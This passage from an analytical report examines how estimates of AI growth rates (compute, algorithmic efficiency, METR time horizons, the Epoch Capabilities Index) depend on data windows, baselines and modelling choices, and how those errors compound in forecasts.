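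A common window requires a value for every factor at the same two dates, and the three windows above overlap only from 2019 to 2023. If models were released at an even pace, a rate fitted to those four years would have about 6.5 times the error of a rate fitted to fourteen years (own arithmetic). Very short windows can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that this implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million×, a year.

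The factors should also describe the same systems. In Epoch AI's analysis of training compute, chip speed, number of chips and training time grew by 1.41×, 1.69× and 1.53× a year when fitted separately, which multiplies to 3.65×. Multiplying the three quantities for each model and then fitting a line gave 4.27×, close to the 4.17× growth in recorded training compute. The product of the separate rates is lower because some models lack a figure for one of the quantities, so each rate was fitted to a different set of models, even though all came from one database. Over ten years, the gap between 3.65× and 4.27× would grow to a factor of nearly 5 (own arithmetic).

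The choice of period can greatly change the fitted rate, even when the method and set of models stay the same. In the benchmark study, the best fit with one change of pace has capability rising 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. With *k* at 0.168, these rates imply that effective compute grew 8× a year in the first period and 60× in the second (own arithmetic). The acceleration may be partly illusory, because the same test found a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

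### The index under low, central and high values

The table below shows the three-factor index recalculated with different values. The central values are the current ones used above. The high value for efficiency is the 60× a year for catching up with existing models, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In the last column, one factor changes and the other two stay at their central values. All products are this report's own calculations.

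| Factor | Low | Central | High | Product if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3× (frontier models after 2018, with the AlphaGo systems) | 5× (largest language models since 2020) | 9.5× (notable language models, 2017–2024) | 83× to 238× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023) | 10× (Ho's best guess) | 60× (MIRI) | 26× to 750× |
| Inference compute | 2.3× (installed Nvidia chips since 2019) | 2.5× (new chips since 2024) | 4.6× (Li, capacity for agents, one year) | 115× to 230× |
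| Product | 16× | 125× | 2,600× | |

The choice of efficiency rate matters most. Moving it from low to high multiplies the product by 29, compared with 2.9 for training compute and 2 for inference compute. It also explains most of the gap between the central product of 125× and the 34× that MacAskill and Moorhouse's unrounded rates give. Replacing Ho's 10× with their 3× would lower the central product to 37.5×. Using the range of 2× to 6× from Bengio and colleagues would give 25× to 75×.

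The highest figure, 2,600×, applies a catch-up rate to the largest training runs and includes growth in language models that ended around 2020. The lowest, 16×, uses an efficiency rate that leaves out post-training, the source of much recent progress. Multiplying the central case by Anthropic's 3× for post-training would give 375×, but would count the same gains twice, because Ho's 10× already includes them.

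Treating the product as the growth of an AI population assumes that each gain in training efficiency produces an equal gain in running efficiency. This assumption isn't in the table, but changing it can have a larger effect than any of the table's low values. Under the square-root relationship discussed earlier, the central case falls from 125× to 18× (own arithmetic). Direct estimates of running efficiency, such as the 3× a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price study mentioned earlier, avoid this assumption.

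### Ten years of compounding

If a log growth rate is wrong by *δ*, a forecast *T* years ahead is wrong by a factor of e^(*δT*). Forecasts using 10× and 25× a year differ by a factor of 2.5 after one year, 98 after five and about 9,500 after ten. The central rate of 125× a year would give growth of about 10²¹× over ten years, roughly 9 billion times the 10¹¹ in MacAskill and Moorhouse's moderate scenario (own arithmetic). Genewein and colleagues, who extrapolate 10× a year for a decade, warn that uncertainty grows so fast that the median forecast may not be much use for decisions.

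A forecaster can also test a rate by compounding it backwards. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency gains of 10× a year imply that training became nearly a million times more efficient in between. Ho doubts that algorithms improved that much, because the two models have similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that help more at larger scale. If he is right, 10× a year may describe that period fairly well, but the rate would not continue without better data and more compute.

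Forecast dates are less sensitive to the growth rate than forecast levels are. A quantity grows a thousandfold in 3.0 years at 10× a year and in 2.1 years at 25×, a difference of about ten months. After three years, the two forecast levels differ by a factor of 16 (own arithmetic). The smaller spread in dates helps only if the forecaster knows how much growth is needed and expects the rate to hold until then.

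In a 2023 simulation, Epoch AI sampled separate growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms, and multiplied the results into effective compute. It compared this with an uncertain estimate of the compute needed for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median arrival date was 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The simulation slowed each factor's growth as it approached a ceiling, so the late dates probably come from runs that neared the ceilings before meeting the requirement. Epoch AI notes that this kind of model may produce a wider spread than one in which the factors affect each other.

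### Which conclusions survive large errors

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a good reply to these problems, which is that their argument needs much less than 25× growth a year. In their moderate scenario, training compute grows only 2.5× a year over the next decade, efficiency 2× and inference compute 2.5×. AI research effort still grows 10¹¹-fold, or about 12× a year. Human research effort grows at most 4% a year, or about 1.5-fold over the same decade. In a more conservative scenario, training compute doesn't grow at all in the decade after AI begins to contribute as much research effort as humans do, and AI research effort still grows 10⁷-fold, or 5× a year.

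They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or slightly less than doubling every year. In the moderate scenario, inference compute alone grows 10,000-fold. Applying the square-root relationship to the training gains lowers the scenario's total growth from 10¹¹ to about 10^7.5, or 5.6× a year (own arithmetic), which is still far more than 600-fold. The conclusion that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort therefore holds at every rate in the table above.

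They go too far in writing that total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That is true if the slowdown is applied to percentage growth, since a hundredth of 2,400% is still 24% a year. But on a log scale, AI research effort grows faster than human research effort only by the factor of 82 given earlier, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave it growing 3.3% a year, below the human rate of up to 4% (own arithmetic).

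The reply also assumes that more research effort keeps producing more progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which the rate of technological progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, because some experiments must run one after another. In that model, a tenfold speed-up takes about 160,000 times today's effort instead of 600 times (own arithmetic). Their conservative scenario still exceeds this, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. Bottlenecks like those in Tadepalli's model could limit progress more, since no amount of AI labour can overcome them while AI can do only some of the tasks.

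The date of parity has much less protection. If human research effort is now *R* times AI research effort, parity comes after

*T* = ln *R* / [*g*(AI) − *g*(human)]

years. The table gives *T* for three growth rates from MacAskill and Moorhouse and three invented values of *R* (own arithmetic).

| Human effort as a multiple of AI effort today | AI effort grows 5× a year | 12.6× a year | 25× a year |
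|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 years | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 million | 8.8 years | 5.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 billion | 13.2 years | 8.3 years | 6.5 years |

The date of parity depends as much on the starting ratio as on the growth rate, so an index that reports only growth omits half of what is needed to estimate it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, and every cell in the table falls within that period. They also say parity could come within years, but that claim is much more sensitive to the choices.

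A slowdown that affects several factors at once can delay the projected dates by years. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The size of the gap after parity depends strongly on the annual growth rate. Ten years after parity, AI research effort would be about 7 million times human effort at 5× a year and about 70 billion times at 12.6× (own arithmetic). Even small rounding differences matter at this scale. For the scenario with a software feedback loop, the paper's text gives 10¹⁶-fold growth, or roughly 40× a year, while its table gives at least 10¹⁷-fold and 50×.

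### What a reader needs to check a rate

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives sources for its factors and an interval for recent growth in training compute, but it states the 25× without an interval. To check a combined rate, a reader needs:

- the value of each factor at the start and end of its window, with dates and the models or chips included
- the reference model for algorithmic efficiency, and whether the rate includes better data, post-training and distilled models
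- the assumed effect of extra compute on performance, if efficiency is what compute doesn't explain
- the exponent on each factor, including the one that converts better training into cheaper running
- an interval for each factor with its coverage, an interval for the product, and the covariances used to get it
- a rate fitted directly to the product over a common window, wherever the data allow one
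- for any forecast of a date, the starting level, the target level and the assumed limits to growth.

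## Comparing the indices with measured performance

Performance tests can check only part of a product index, which combines what goes into AI systems with how many of them can run. METR records whether a single agent finishes each task, so a model gets the same time horizon whether a company runs one copy or ten million. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. These measurements can therefore test effective compute, the product of the other two factors, but not the number of instances.

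### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take skilled people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time instead. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

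probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (¼)^(1/*β*), which can be far shorter than *h*. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) imply a *β* of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours (own arithmetic).

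A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% averaged across two-hour tasks, not a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates a growth rate by fitting a straight line to ln *h* against each model's release date. This rate therefore depends on the baseline and window, just as the rates for compute do.

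### Doubling times before and after the 2026 revision

METR's original analysis, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the pace as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that this suggestion rested on only six data points. By August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2024 at more like 185 days. The two doubling times for 2024 imply growth of 8× and 3.9× over the year (own arithmetic).

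In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the test by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The revision also eased a shortage of long tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* had noted that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the frontier moved during 2025. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31.

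The table compares the doubling times. Growth factors are own arithmetic, and the brackets hold METR's confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Window | Old tasks: doubling time | Growth per year | New tasks: doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6× | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6× | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
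| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

The long-run rate barely changed, partly because METR didn't retest models from before 2023 and reused its old estimates for them. The estimated rate since 2024 rose from 10× to 17× a year without any new progress in AI. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new task sets measure slightly different things.

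Much of the change came from the baseline. The estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose only from 289 to 320 minutes. Together, these revisions raised the estimated growth rate between the two models from 4.4× to 5.3× a year, and the lower GPT-4 estimate accounts for four fifths of the increase on a log scale (own arithmetic).

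### Later corrections and the limit of the test

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every fit slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Over a three-year window, cutting the final horizon by 20% lowers a growth rate of 6.9× a year to 6.4× (own arithmetic).

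The correction prompted METR (2026) to try other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. The result for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of analysis because that model was closest to the limit of the test.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
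| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

At this level, a better record on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, and when METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply, and the test has too few very long tasks to keep it high at longer task lengths.

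Measurement error affects growth rates less than it affects individual horizons. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 6.3× a year using the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and would have grown 4.7× a year using the lowest estimate, with GPT-4's figure unchanged (own arithmetic). More than halving the final value therefore lowers the annual growth factor by only a quarter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion by carrying the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Errors cancel out of the growth rate if they are common to every horizon. An error that grows with task length would change the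 rate, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

The test is nearing the limit of what it can measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a record horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she raised that figure only slightly to allow for faster recent growth. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the original task set can't be used to check whether a 24-hour forecast came true. In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities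 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Four curves through the same points

The straight line on METR's chart is also a modelling choice. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits the data with a model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Unlike METR's own curve, this model allows two tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty. The post tries four shapes for how ability grows over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

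All four shapes predict held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts diverge. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from forecasts of fully automated coding.

| Shape of the ability curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
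| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months at the first threshold and 31 months at the second. The post also includes a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data give no information about when that date would be.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's measurements go back to 2019, and that he would expect the straight line and a slightly faster power law to fit the full period best. When the post's author added the older models, the four fits remained about equally good, although the early data put a visible kink in the trend. The data also leave longer forecasts uncertain. METR notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, the arrival of a fully automated coder can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on how quickly horizon growth speeds up, and that there is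 little data on this rate.

The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the post treats errors in the guesses of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty. The dispute matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to delegate to an AI system, but according to the post, it shifts forecast dates by only a year or so.

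### A product of S-shaped curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. Its midpoint, after which growth in hours per year starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They then proposed a multiplicative model:

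*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*)

where *b* is the ability of the underlying model, *r* is the quality of its trained reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve over time. The fit puts the midpoint for *b* in November 2024 and the midpoint for *r* in June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over just as the older source of progress was flattening, and the horizon would level off after mid-2026 unless something new replaced it.

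The model resembles a product index, except that its factors have ceilings. An S-curve grows exponentially well before its midpoint, so a product of several S-curves does too. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of *k* S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows like e^(*kx*) at first. It then behaves roughly like exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²), where *x* is time and *α* is the gap between midpoints. The slope of the logarithm is then *k* − *x*/*α* (own derivation), so the growth rate declines steadily to zero as the factors level off one by one. It can stay constant only if new factors keep being added. The same is true of a product index. If training compute stopped growing, the central index would drop at once from 125× a year to 25× (own arithmetic).

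The evidence for the slowdown is weaker than the theory. Ge and colleagues compare the curves by squared error in minutes, and the single S-curve scores 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But when errors are measured in minutes, the score depends almost entirely on the newest models. Doubling the estimate for GPT-4, from about 5 minutes to 10, would add only about 2 to the score (own arithmetic). METR fits logarithms, so a twofold error has the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their curves have more parameters. They present the slowdown as a plausible alternative and say their aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

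METR objects that data from before an S-curve's midpoint can't determine its ceiling, because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Later results support this. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which is June 2025 for the single curve. The frontier models on either side of that date, o3 and GPT-5, had horizons of 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling must be roughly three to five hours, or four to seven on METR's new tasks (own arithmetic). Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the month the paper appeared. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer from that period, likewise concludes that the 12-hour data point, though noisy, seems to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth. METR's most sceptical estimate for Opus 4.6, about five hours, would still fit under the higher ceiling.

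The two-part model is harder to test on METR's tasks, because it diverges from the exponential only after July 2026, when the frontier had already passed the 16-hour limit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 162 in June 2026 to 174 in November, which is fairly clear evidence that progress had not levelled off when the two-part model predicted it would.

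### The Epoch Capabilities Index

This index uses published benchmark scores rather than human task times. Its statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each AI model a single ability, using the values that best reproduce all those scores. Old and new benchmarks can share one scale because some AI models have been tested on both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

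Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Using data up to September 2026, it gets 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, fitting each rate to the models that set a record at release.

The earlier rate depends heavily on where the window starts. The figure of 8 points a year uses data from December 2021 onward, so it includes the jump to GPT-4, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, growth is only 1.3 points a year (own arithmetic), but this figure is also very uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is nine points wide. Growth appears to have accelerated with either starting point, but the increase in the rate could be anything from twofold to tenfold. Epoch AI also notes that its test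 looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

The pace may have risen again. The trend for reasoning models implied a score of 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The latest record, Claude Fable 5.2's 174, is at the top of that interval. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the same period with access to internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3× to 3×.

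Public scores also show faster growth in the later period. Anthropic's best score rose 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 24 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2 (our calculation).

### Why a score can't be read as "times more capable"

Progress on this index can be described as "twice as fast", because moving the zero or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio of two slopes. This assumes that ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Scores on the index don't show that one model is "twice as capable" as another, because the ratio of two scores depends on where the scale has its zero.

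From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the Epoch score rose 23%, from 126 to 155, while the time horizon grew about 200-fold (own arithmetic). Neither figure measures how many times more capable Claude Opus 4.6 is than GPT-4.

An index score gives only a rough estimate of a model's horizon. On average over that period, the horizon doubled for every 3.7-point rise in the index (own arithmetic). But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, and their horizons are 214 and 320 minutes.

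The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, so it is meaningful to say that it doubled, but this doesn't imply that capability doubled. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve for how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of the flat range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the faster growth that METR measured since 2023 may reflect the shape of the curve rather than faster progress in AI.

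The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the failures that remain tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

O'Neill and colleagues ignore these limits in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They base their trend in task length on 10 of METR's 32 models, those with "gpt" in the name, and treat growth in task length as growth in capability. They also quote a growth rate for training compute.

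Comparing only one company's models can be a sensible way to hold some things constant, but a model's name is a poor guide to which models belong together. Selecting models by "GPT" in their names excludes OpenAI's o3, a frontier reasoning model that METR lists without those letters. It would admit gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker open model that OpenAI released two days before GPT-5. The choice of final model also affects the growth rate. On METR's old tasks, growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 3.6× a year. Ending with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days later, gives 4.4× (own arithmetic). Compounded over ten years, the two rates give total growth that differs by a factor of about six.

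The change of units is the more serious problem, and a better sample of models wouldn't fix it. A 3.6-fold increase in task length could accompany a much smaller change in how much useful work AI does, or a larger one if the longer tasks include some that had been delaying other work. The fitted line describes the length of software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Using its slope as a growth rate for capability, and then for economic effects, needs a separate argument.

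### From compute to time horizon

If the horizon *H* depends on effective compute through a constant exponent *κ*, then

*g*(*H*) = *κ* × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

An exponent of one would mean that the horizon grows as fast as effective compute. The table gives *κ* for METR's three growth rates on its current tasks and two estimates of growth in effective compute (own arithmetic). The first estimate, 13.5× a year, comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's long-run rates. The second, 50× a year, is the recent 5× for training compute times Ho's best guess of 10× for efficiency.

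| Growth of the time horizon | Effective compute grows 13.5× | Effective compute grows 50× |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6× (2019–2025) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 6.9× (since 2023) | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 17× (since 2024) | 1.10 | 0.73 |

Pairing the long-run rates gives an exponent of 0.50, and pairing the recent 6.9× with the recent 50× gives 0.49. On that reading, the horizon grows roughly as the square root of effective compute, and the index tracks performance quite well once it has the right exponent. But the agreement depends on Ho's 10×. The ends of its 80% interval, 2× and 50×, would change the recent exponent to 0.84 and 0.35 (own arithmetic). Pairing a long-run rate with a recent one shifts the exponent by as much.

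*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses no separate efficiency rate. Whitfill and colleagues treat the horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assume that compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Because the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates over 2019–2025, these assumptions imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

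The horizon grows 3.6× a year and compute 5×, which gives a constant of proportionality of 0.80. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, the horizon would double every 15 months instead of every 6.4. The forecast delay also depends on the period used to fit the horizon's growth rate. METR's rate since 2023 gives a constant of 1.20 and a doubling time of 10 months after the slowdown (own arithmetic).

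It also depends on compute driving the horizon, which the two trends alone don't show. On a log scale, both trends are straight lines in time, and any two rising straight lines are perfectly correlated. Suppose compute grows 4.5× a year with models typically a factor of 3 off the trend, the horizon grows 3.6× a year with models typically a factor of 1.5 off, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Over six years of evenly spaced releases, the correlation between the logarithms would be about 0.91. The logarithm of a savings balance growing at a fixed interest rate would have an even higher correlation with the logarithm of the horizon, 0.98, because the balance has no scatter (own arithmetic).

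Departures from the trends are more informative, because if compute drives performance, a model with unusually large compute for its date should score unusually well. The earlier comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 goes against this prediction, since GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute but scored 150 on the Epoch index, compared with 147 for Grok 4. One pair is weak evidence, particularly because the companies used different methods. The Llama families in the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues are a fairer test, and within them more compute brings higher scores.

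Changes in growth rates also test the indices. Performance sped up during 2024 on both measures. Epoch AI dates the break to April on its own index and to October on METR's. Training compute for the largest language models has grown at a single rate of 5× a year since 2020, with no matching break. If performance depended only on compute, with a constant exponent, it should not have accelerated. A product index can explain the acceleration only if algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, also improved faster. That is plausible given the arrival of reasoning models, but researchers usually infer efficiency from the same performance data, so this explanation isn't independent evidence for the index.

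A slowdown in compute growth, such as the one OpenAI projects from about 2028, would test Whitfill and colleagues' model much better than any number of years of steady growth. If growth in the horizon slowed in proportion, that would support the model, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure the horizon.
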